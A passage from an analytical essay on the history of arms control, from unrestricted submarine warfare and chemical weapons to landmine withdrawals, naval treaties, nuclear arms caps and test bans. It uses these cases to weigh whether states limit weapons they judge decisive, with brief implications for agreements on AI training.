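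In a December 1916 staff paper, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that submarines freed from the rule could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. He expected the United States to enter the war, but too late to matter. The Kaiser agreed in January 1917, and unrestricted attacks began on 1 February.

Holtzendorff's memorandum is unusually good evidence for the utility thesis because he wrote it before the decision and argued that the weapon would settle the war. The submarines reached his target for a few months, but Britain organised its merchant ships into convoys and held out, and the United States declared war in April. The German government thus broke an important rule and gained a powerful enemy because it wrongly judged the weapon decisive.

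Events after the war fit this pattern less well. Britain, which depended on shipping more than any other great power, tried to have submarines abolished, but France and others refused. Governments instead restated the old rule in a naval treaty of 1930 and again in a protocol of 1936, which Germany also accepted. They knew by then what submarines could do to merchant shipping, so the weapon's value was neither low nor unknown when they made this commitment. But they gave up very little in peacetime, because each navy kept its submarines and promised only to limit how it would use them in a future war.

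On the day Britain entered the war in September 1939, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently because its commander mistook her for an armed ship. Over the following year, Germany dropped most of its remaining restrictions on submarine attacks. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine attacks, but in December 1941 it ordered them against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Its submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

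A weapon's judged value may not be the whole explanation. Lamberth and Scharre find that rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances have generally held up worse in war than complete bans. This rule also required a submarine to give up the concealment that protected it. But a navy could always have obeyed by not attacking merchant ships. Germany largely held back from such attacks around Britain for part of 1916, then abandoned that restraint when its leaders came to believe that sinking merchant ships would win the war.

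### Chemical weapons

In 1899 the delegates at The Hague also banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread harmful gas. No army had such shells yet, and the American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could show them to be especially cruel. The ban covered only projectiles. At Ypres in 1915 the German army released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. Both sides later fired gas shells in large numbers.

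The next agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned the use of gas but not its possession. Britain, France and the Soviet Union added that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke the rule. In practice, the protocol became a promise not to use gas first, and each state could keep a stock as a deterrent. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, but it followed much the same policy after 1969, when it gave up biological weapons and Laird defended chemical weapons as a deterrent.

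The policy lasted for about twenty years. In 1987 the United States resumed making chemical weapons, now binary shells that carry two less dangerous chemicals, which mix in flight to form nerve gas. In 1989 President George H. W. Bush offered to destroy 98 percent of the American stockpile under a treaty but wanted to keep the rest until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. He and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in June 1990 to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. In May 1991 Bush dropped the demand to keep 2 percent and promised that once the treaty was in force the United States would not use chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 and ratified it in April 1997.

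The Pentagon had kept its chemical weapons for a war in Europe, which became very unlikely between 1989 and 1991. By 1991 Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, and the United States had already shipped its chemical shells out of West Germany.

The Gulf War of early 1991 suggested that other weapons could deter chemical attacks. Iraq had used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, but it did not use gas against the American-led coalition. The coalition had protective suits and overwhelming conventional forces, and the US government had hinted at a terrible response. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 1994 that good protection and the threat of superior force could deter such attacks without an American chemical arsenal.

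This is weaker evidence than the 1969 papers, because Shalikashvili was defending a treaty his government had already signed, and nobody knows for certain why Saddam Hussein held back. The United States also had other reasons to disarm. Many of its shells were old, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of the older stock. Iraq's use of gas had also made American officials more anxious to keep it from other countries. Tucker suspected a similar motive behind the renunciation of germ weapons.

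The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally but set conditions for giving up chemical weapons. Bush tied his promise to a treaty that other states would have to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans production and possession as well as use, and, as an essay from the Hoover Institution stresses, it gives an international organisation intrusive powers to check compliance. This is roughly what one would expect for a weapon that had lost most but not all of its value.

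### Anti-personnel mines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it. It can slow an army down but cannot win a war, so it falls between marginal and decisive. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention on 3 and 4 December 1997. The convention forbids its members to use, make, keep or transfer such mines under any circumstances. China, Russia and the United States never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that President Bill Clinton had been an early champion of a ban, but that the United States argued it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula.

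Most of the European governments that joined had no such front line. Some soldiers also doubted that the mines were of much military use. In a study published by the ICRC in 1996, Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, examined wars since 1940 and found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had affected the outcome of any of them. This evidence does not show how each government judged the weapon when it signed. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, stayed out until 2012.

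Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how states judged mines, because it made an attack on Russia's other neighbours easier to imagine and showed what mines could do. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in the summer and autumn of 2022. The Russian general Sergei Surovikin then ordered a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields. The line played a large part in stopping Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Mines slow attackers and push them into areas that the defender's artillery and drones already cover.

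Five states on NATO's eastern edge gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). Each exit took effect six months after notice.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
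| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025), issued on 18 March, the ministers supported withdrawing from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". They did not argue there that mines in particular work well. Elsewhere, the Baltic ministers called mines an effective and fairly cheap way to block infantry, according to Militarnyi's *Baltic Defense Ministers Support Their Countries' Withdrawal from Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Treaty*.

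Spending is better evidence than statements. In October 2026 a Finnish colonel said that the army was preparing to buy a million anti-personnel mines, about as many as Finland had destroyed after it joined the mine-ban treaty. In *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, Zaghloul (2026) reports a budget of about 100 million euros and plans for Finnish factories to be producing the mines by 2028. Abramson notes that Lithuania and Poland also plan to make mines.

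Estonia's withdrawal is harder to explain by military value. On the day of the joint statement, its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that Estonia had no plans to develop, stockpile or use anti-personnel mines, and Euronews (2025) quotes him as wanting the region to decide "in solidarity and coordination". Estonia seems to have left to keep an option open, support its neighbours and signal to Russia. But Delval and Rogers say that the three Baltic states' joint defensive belt, which will be up to 50 kilometres deep, now includes anti-personnel mines for use if fighting starts.

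The convention's exit rule probably led the five to withdraw sooner. A state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. The rule was meant to hold members to the ban in wartime, but it also gave governments that feared war a reason to leave beforehand. Ukraine's situation showed its neighbours what might happen if they waited. Unable to withdraw, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when it joined. Delval and Rogers find this hard to defend, because the whole purpose of the treaty is to restrain the use of mines in war. In December 2025 the other members declared that the convention does not allow suspension. UN News (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025.

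The United States, which was not a party to the mine ban treaty, has also loosened its policy. Abramson describes a directive of 2 December 2025 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the limits on where American forces may lay mines.

No other state had followed the five out of the landmine convention by early December 2026. CTV News' *Landmine ban treaty facing 'greatest test'* (2026) reported five withdrawals on 24 November, and Global Rift reported 162 remaining members on 3 December. The states that left are the members that most fear a Russian invasion, and nearly all the others have stayed.

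The five governments now thought they faced greater danger. The reverse happened in South Africa, where the bombs lost their purpose as the threat receded. The mines themselves had changed little since 1997 and were no less harmful. Global Rift cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84 percent of them were civilians.

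### Promises made before the value is known

States banned bombing from balloons when it barely worked, and much of Europe gave up mines when few governments expected an invasion. Both promises required little sacrifice at the time, and the states that later saw the most use for the weapon did not stay bound by them. A government's signature under those conditions is therefore poor evidence that it will accept the same limit once it thinks the weapon matters.

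These four weapons were chosen because the commitments on them changed, so they cannot show how often such changes happen. Expanding bullets show that a government can also come to accept a limit on a weapon it still finds useful. Britain refused to accept the 1899 ban on them but had given in by 1907 because using them was damaging its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted them. Britain could fight without expanding bullets, so the case is weak evidence about decisive weapons.

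Some scholars of the law of war also think people dismiss early rules too quickly. They have studied rules that states made before a weapon was widely used in battle, and they argue that even a failed rule gives later lawyers something to build on. The 1868 ban on explosive bullets did not cover the expanding bullets that Britain began to make in the 1890s, but delegates in 1899 used its language against them. The 1923 draft rules of air warfare never became a treaty, yet the League of Nations invoked them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s, and a Tokyo court treated them as binding custom in a 1963 case about the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. States did not agree on formal rules for attacking targets on land from the air until 1977.

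This is a fair point about law, but it does little to weaken the utility thesis. The rules of 1977 came seventy-eight years after the balloon declaration, and aircraft destroyed many cities in between. Those rules protect civilians but do not limit how many bombers a state may own. Gas is a better example for these scholars, because a narrow declaration in 1899 led, through the Geneva Protocol, to complete renunciation in 1993. But the United States took that last step only after its military need for gas had shrunk. Early rules may well shape what states agree to, but a weapon's judged value has more influence on when they agree.

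Governments would therefore find a limit on AI training easiest to sign while they were unsure what advanced AI could do for their armed forces, but a commitment made then would also mean the least. Zaghloul sees a related problem in Finland's conduct. On 28 October 2026, nine days after news of the planned mine purchase, President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister convened leaders from 29 countries to discuss keeping the most advanced AI under human control. Stubb had justified leaving the mine ban by pointing out that Russia never joined it, and any government could make the same argument against an AI agreement that did not include a rival it feared.

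Lamberth and Scharre observe that none of the agreements of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tried to stop the spread of the underlying science and technology. Engineers went on improving engines and airframes while the balloon ban was in force, so the value of bombing rose without anyone violating the ban. A training limit, by contrast, would restrict the work that makes AI more capable, so it might slow the rise in value that undid the earlier commitments. It could do so only if it also held back rivals and researchers did not find ways to get the same abilities from much less computation.

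## Decisive weapons that states capped but kept

The early bans on air bombing and gas shells came before anyone knew how effective those weapons would be. By contrast, governments already believed that battleships in 1921 and nuclear weapons after 1945 decided wars, yet they accepted limits on both, and some of the limits lasted for decades. These agreements are the best evidence that states can limit a decisive weapon. But they all left the main rivals with large forces, and the one serious attempt to give up the atomic bomb altogether failed.

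### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The report argued that inspectors alone were unlikely to be able to police national plants, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, any national plant would be an obvious violation.

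The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to a United Nations commission on 14 June, adding that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The commission approved the American version in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

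*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They explain the failure of the Baruch Plan in different ways. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing hostility of the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent.

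Moscow had reason to see it that way. The United States would have given up a handful of bombs but kept the knowledge to build more, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before building their first. Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided. It asked the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. President Truman told Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

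The plan's failure fits premise 1, since neither government would risk being without the bomb while its rival might have it. But distrust and the lack of a working inspection system might have been enough to defeat the plan even for a less valuable weapon. And the United States did formally offer to give up a decisive weapon on conditions, though historians disagree about whether it expected the Soviet Union to accept them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the shock of the bomb briefly made governments take seriously ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

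### Battleships

Most naval officers in 1921 believed that the side with the stronger line of battleships would control the sea. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building more at great expense, and Japan was spending roughly a third of its national budget on its navy. When the Washington conference opened that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by offering to scrap thirty American ships, half of them still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. His proposal covered more than sixty ships, totaling nearly 1.9 million tons.

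The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 followed his plan fairly closely. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, which it called capital ships, and separately capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers.

| State | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 18 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 22 |
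| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 10 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties agreed not to start any for ten years.

Japan's naval planners believed they needed 70 percent of American strength to defeat a fleet that had crossed the Pacific, but the treaty gave them 60. American codebreakers had read the telegrams that allowed Japan's delegates to settle for 60 percent, so Hughes knew he could hold out for it. In return for Japan's agreement, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Without strong bases there, an American fleet would have found it very hard to fight near Japan. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the limits on ships and bases as an attempt to make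 defence easier than attack in the Pacific, but also counts the ratio as a case of two powers using arms control to keep an advantage over a third.

The competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less tightly. The treaty allowed any number of cruisers under 10,000 tons with guns no larger than 8 inches, and the navies were soon building cruisers up to those limits. In 1930, governments capped the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. The original treaty also indirectly helped to create the carriers that would replace the battleship. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, while Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

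After the other powers refused its demand for equality, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which ended two years later. In 1937 it began building *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Japan no longer considered 60 percent of American battleship tonnage enough, because it had seized Manchuria in 1931 and now had ambitions in China that could lead to war with the United States. Its officers did not value battleships more highly than before.

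### Strategic missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range nuclear forces when each could already destroy the other. Perkovich's *No Losers* traces the process to a secret letter of January 1967 from President Lyndon Johnson to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Johnson was under pressure to build missile defences and more missiles, and expected that if he did, Kosygin would have to do the same. He wrote that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without becoming much safer.

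His reasoning depended on the secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A bomb that only one side has may settle a war. Once both sides have hundreds of warheads that would survive an attack, neither can escape destruction by adding a thousand more. Nuclear weapons are still decisive, since a state without any would be at its rival's mercy. But the last few thousand warheads are close to redundant, and the two governments limited those while keeping the rest.

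| Agreement | Main ceiling | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers frozen at 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet | Ran for five years, and both sides then kept to it informally |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250 | Never ratified, but broadly observed until 1986 |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
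| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | Replaced by New START |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | In force from 2011 to February 2026 |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 added a limit on missile defences.

The early agreements counted launchers because satellites could detect them. Missile silos and submarines under construction are hard to hide, but satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by fitting several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while both countries observed SALT I. START I limited warheads as well as launchers, and let each side send inspectors to check how many warheads a missile carried.

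By Perkovich's figures, the American stockpile fell from a peak of about 31,000 warheads to roughly 4,000, and the Soviet, later Russian, stockpile fell from about 40,000 to a similar level. Many of these cuts happened because the Cold War ended, not because a treaty required them. Even the 1,550 deployed warheads New START permitted could destroy any country. The treaties also allowed each side to replace old missiles with better ones. Perkovich adds that American military leaders usually support such agreements only in return for funding for weapons the agreements do not limit.

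New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped taking part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, though it said it would stay within the ceilings. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did too. Six months after the expiry, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had not taken up the offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

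In July the Russian diplomat Gennady Gatilov said that the United States had not spoken of increasing its number of warheads outright. But he claimed it had confirmed that it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and make some aircraft nuclear-capable again (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, a report for Russian state media). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

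The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning President Donald Trump had said that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, then called deep cuts in the American arsenal "a hard thing" to do.

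China is the main obstacle to a new ceiling. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, a count that seems to include retired warheads. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping did not repeat the usual Chinese demand that the other two make deep cuts first, but it is unclear whether he has dropped it. China could easily accept an equal cap only if it were high enough to let China keep building. A cap at present levels would fix China's inferiority in place, much as the Washington treaty did Japan's.

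### Banning the tests that could be seen

Nuclear test bans limit weapons development rather than capping arsenals. Designers can build a crude bomb without testing it, and the United States dropped an untested design on Hiroshima. But a hydrogen bomb small enough to fit on a missile is much harder to get right, and a state that could not test would have struggled to build one in the 1950s. The test bans are therefore the nearest precedent for a limit on developing a decisive weapon.

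The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The following month it exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The negotiators meanwhile disagreed about how to verify a ban on underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government would accept no more than three.

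The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where fallout and other signs would reveal them, but allowed them underground. The treaty addressed public fear of fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that the nuclear states kept testing underground to develop new weapons. About two-thirds of all American tests took place after the signing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the government ran a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintained its laboratories and stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere.

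France and China refused to join the ban. France had only just begun testing, and China did not explode its first bomb until October 1964. Both went on to develop hydrogen bombs with tests in the atmosphere, as the nuclear powers that accepted the ban had already done.

### The 150-kiloton threshold

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides could still make bigger weapons, because designers could test the first stage of a hydrogen bomb at full power and the second at reduced power, then calculate how the complete weapon would behave. The American W88 warhead, from the 1980s, has a yield of about 475 kilotons.

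Measuring compliance was the difficult part. A seismograph records the magnitude of the shaking, and analysts work out the explosion's yield from it. The relationship depends on the rock. Seismologists later fitted these approximate formulas to the main American and Soviet test sites, with the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: magnitude ≈ 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

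A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. The Nevada formula gives a yield of about 470 kilotons for that magnitude, because the hard, cold rock under Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada. American analysts knew they had to correct for this, but they disagreed about how much.

The Reagan administration concluded that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts how arguments over Soviet cheating held the treaty up in the Senate. In 1988 the two countries let each other's scientists set up instruments beside an explosion in Nevada and another at Semipalatinsk to compare the true yields with the seismic readings. They agreed on new inspection rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. Both had said since 1976 that they would respect the threshold, so doubts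 about detection delayed ratification more than they delayed restraint.

### A ban on every explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed it by 158 votes to 3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated, and nine of their ratifications are still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

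President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, but the US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, well short of the two-thirds majority needed for ratification. Opponents argued that it would make American weapons harder to modernise and that other countries would cheat undetected. Even so, the United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since September 1992. American governments have been willing to stop testing but not to give up the right to resume. In 2018, for example, the first Trump administration promised not to resume testing unless it became necessary to keep the arsenal safe and effective.

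Hall notes that France and China announced during the negotiations that they needed more tests before they could stop. France carried out its last series in 1995 and 1996, saying that the tests would provide data for computer simulations, and then signed the treaty and dismantled its test site. China tested for the last time in July 1996, two months before it signed.

### How laboratories replaced the test site

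A modern warhead works in steps. Conventional explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell until it starts a chain reaction. Hydrogen gas inside the shell boosts the explosion, and X-rays from the explosion compress the second stage, which releases most of the energy. A full test shows whether the whole sequence works, but American laboratories learned to study the steps separately.

In subcritical experiments, scientists use explosives to squeeze plutonium under conditions that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Powerful X-ray machines photograph mock warheads, made with other heavy metals, as they implode. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers briefly produce temperatures and pressures like those inside the second stage. Scientists combine the results in supercomputer calculations, which they check against records from more than a thousand earlier tests. The laboratories can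 then judge whether ageing parts still work and whether a replacement will behave like the original. A 2006 study, for instance, found that most of the plutonium shells would last at least 85 years.

Simulation cost billions of dollars a year, but it let the United States stop nuclear testing without losing confidence in its weapons. It only partly explains why testing stopped, because Congress imposed a pause in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and before most of the simulation machines existed. The machines mainly made the pause easy to continue. In 1999, when the simulation programme was still new, several senators cited doubts about it as a reason to vote against the test ban treaty. Simulation is more reliable for designs close to those already tested than for entirely new ones.

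A halt to testing probably also favours the United States. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45, so a ban helps preserve its lead in knowledge. Experts interviewed by *Defense News* warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up (Losey, 2025). This explains why a government that highly values nuclear weapons might still want everyone to stop testing them.

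### Testing since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis". His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some officials seemed to think he meant missiles. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied that the United States planned to resume nuclear explosions, and eleven months later the Council on Foreign Relations found that it had not resumed them. In a September talk, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, said that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring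 how to resume them.

The dispute is about explosions too small to detect reliably. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It has made similar accusations against Russia. Kimball told diplomats in October, in a second Arms Control Association talk, *The CTBT at 30* (2026), that nobody had independently confirmed these claims and that the seismic data from Lop Nur were inconclusive. The treaty's monitoring system works better than its designers expected, and in 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, a blast of less than one kiloton. But it may not be able to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or a minor earthquake, and the short-notice inspections that could settle the question cannot happen until the treaty enters into force.

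A state can make a nuclear test harder to detect by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shaking. On 30 September, the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the accusations against China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

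American and Chinese officials also met quietly during 2026 to discuss the testing allegations, according to the Arms Control Association. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that Washington was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the halt in testing, which it said Russia still observed (RT, *Захарова*, 2026). North Korea is the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

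### What the lasting limits had in common

The states that accepted these limits kept enough of the weapon to feel safe. Japan had ten battleships and an ocean between itself and the American fleet, and the superpowers had thousands of warheads. The test bans did not reduce existing arsenals. The Baruch Plan would have left each government with no bombs and relied on an untried authority to ensure that its rival had none.

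Breaches were also fairly easy to see. A battleship takes years to build in a shipyard, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere scatters fallout across borders. When negotiators could not detect something, they usually left it out, as they did with underground tests in 1963 and with warheads in SALT I. When they included something hard to measure, accusations followed. Wan, Tefera and colleagues studied 128 arms control treaties in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. They think the most durable inspection systems appeared when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it.

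The nuclear limits mostly forbade steps that their parties no longer needed to take. The United States and the Soviet Union had no use for thousands of extra missiles, and by 1996 the five major nuclear powers had completed their main test programmes. The limit on battleships is the exception, because Japan accepted fewer than its planners thought necessary. The treaty that set this limit lasted only fourteen years.

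These conditions come from a handful of successes and do not guarantee that a limit will last. New START still left both sides with more than enough weapons when it expired, but it ended partly because the United States had become worried about a third country the treaty did not cover.

The record therefore contradicts the broad claim that states never limit decisive weapons, but not premise 1, which is about giving them up. It also suggests that limits are harder to secure before states have the weapon. The great powers accepted ceilings on battleships and missiles they already had, and stopped tests from which they had already learned what they needed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and China rejected the 1963 treaty, because each would have had to stop before it had the bomb.

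## Whether judged military value explains these decisions

Most of the cases so far are consistent with premise 1, but they give it little support if "decisive" just means "whatever states refuse to give up", because the premise would then be true by definition.

### Judgements recorded before the decision

We can avoid this problem by using evidence of judged value that predates the decision. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) does this for a related question. To show that governments feared inspections, it cites a British Admiralty memorandum of 1932 and a CIA report of 1951, both written while governments were still discussing limits, rather than inferring the fear from the failure of the talks. The same standard gives mixed results for the cases already described.

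| Decision | Judgement on record beforehand | Result for the utility thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Germany frees its submarines, 1917 | Navy staff expected to defeat Britain in five months | Supports it |
| Japan accepts the battleship ratio, 1922 | Planners wanted 70 percent of American strength and got 60 | Shows that a state may cap a decisive weapon |
| Sweden gives up the bomb, 1968 | The military wanted it in 1954, and planners later counted on Western help | Partly supports it |
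| United States gives up germ weapons, 1969 | White House staff saw no clear use for lethal agents | Supports it |
| South Africa dismantles its bombs, from 1989 | Little besides de Klerk's speech of 1993, made afterwards | Cannot test it |
| Ukraine hands over its warheads, 1994 | Officials and legislators disagreed about their value | Counts partly against it |

An early date is not enough, because officials often disagree. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep biological weapons, while the President's science advisers wanted to scrap them. If a historian waits for the outcome and then treats the winners' opinion as the state's judgement, the thesis becomes circular again. The historian should use the judgement of the people with authority to decide, usually a head of government and a few ministers, and should identify them before looking at what they did.

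Officials may also play down a weapon they already expect to lose, so it helps to check the reasons they gave. Laird's office had a motive to disparage germ weapons because it hoped to save gas. But the objections raised in 1969, such as that disease takes days to develop, were facts about the weapon that anyone could verify.

### Norms against using a weapon

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that military value cannot explain why governments singled out gas. He uses genealogy, which traces how a moral belief grew out of particular arguments and accidents instead of assuming that the weapon's nature produced it. Gas was not obviously worse than other weapons. *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) estimates that gas injured about 1.3 million people in the First World War and killed more than 90,000, a much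 smaller share of its casualties than shells killed.

Price finds that the Hague declaration of 1899 put gas in a separate category before any army had used it in battle. An old revulsion against poison and the idea that civilised nations did not fight that way both helped to set gas apart. The rule failed in 1915, but people could now describe gas as a forbidden weapon, and each later war fought without gas made its use more shocking. McCauley and Payne also find the 1899 ban extraordinary, because the people who denounce a new weapon are usually its victims or rivals who lack it.

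Price's account raises a difficulty for the utility thesis, because a norm can lower a weapon's judged value. An army that expects never to use gas will train few soldiers to fight with it, and may then report that gas isn't much use. That low opinion would be partly an effect of the norm. This probably happened to some extent with gas between the world wars. It explains the American decision on germ weapons less convincingly, given the physical objections to those weapons and the nuclear arsenal that could do the same job.

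Nina Tannenwald makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She used declassified papers to compare American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991, asking whether fear of retaliation or a lack of suitable targets could explain what leaders did. She concludes that these reasons were not enough after 1945, and that a growing sense that using nuclear weapons was wrong also held leaders back. Some of her best evidence comes from men who resented this taboo, such as President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, who agreed in March 1953 that it would have to be destroyed.

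Public opposition to using nuclear weapons may be less firm than Tannenwald's account implies. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when it was no more likely to work than the conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work.

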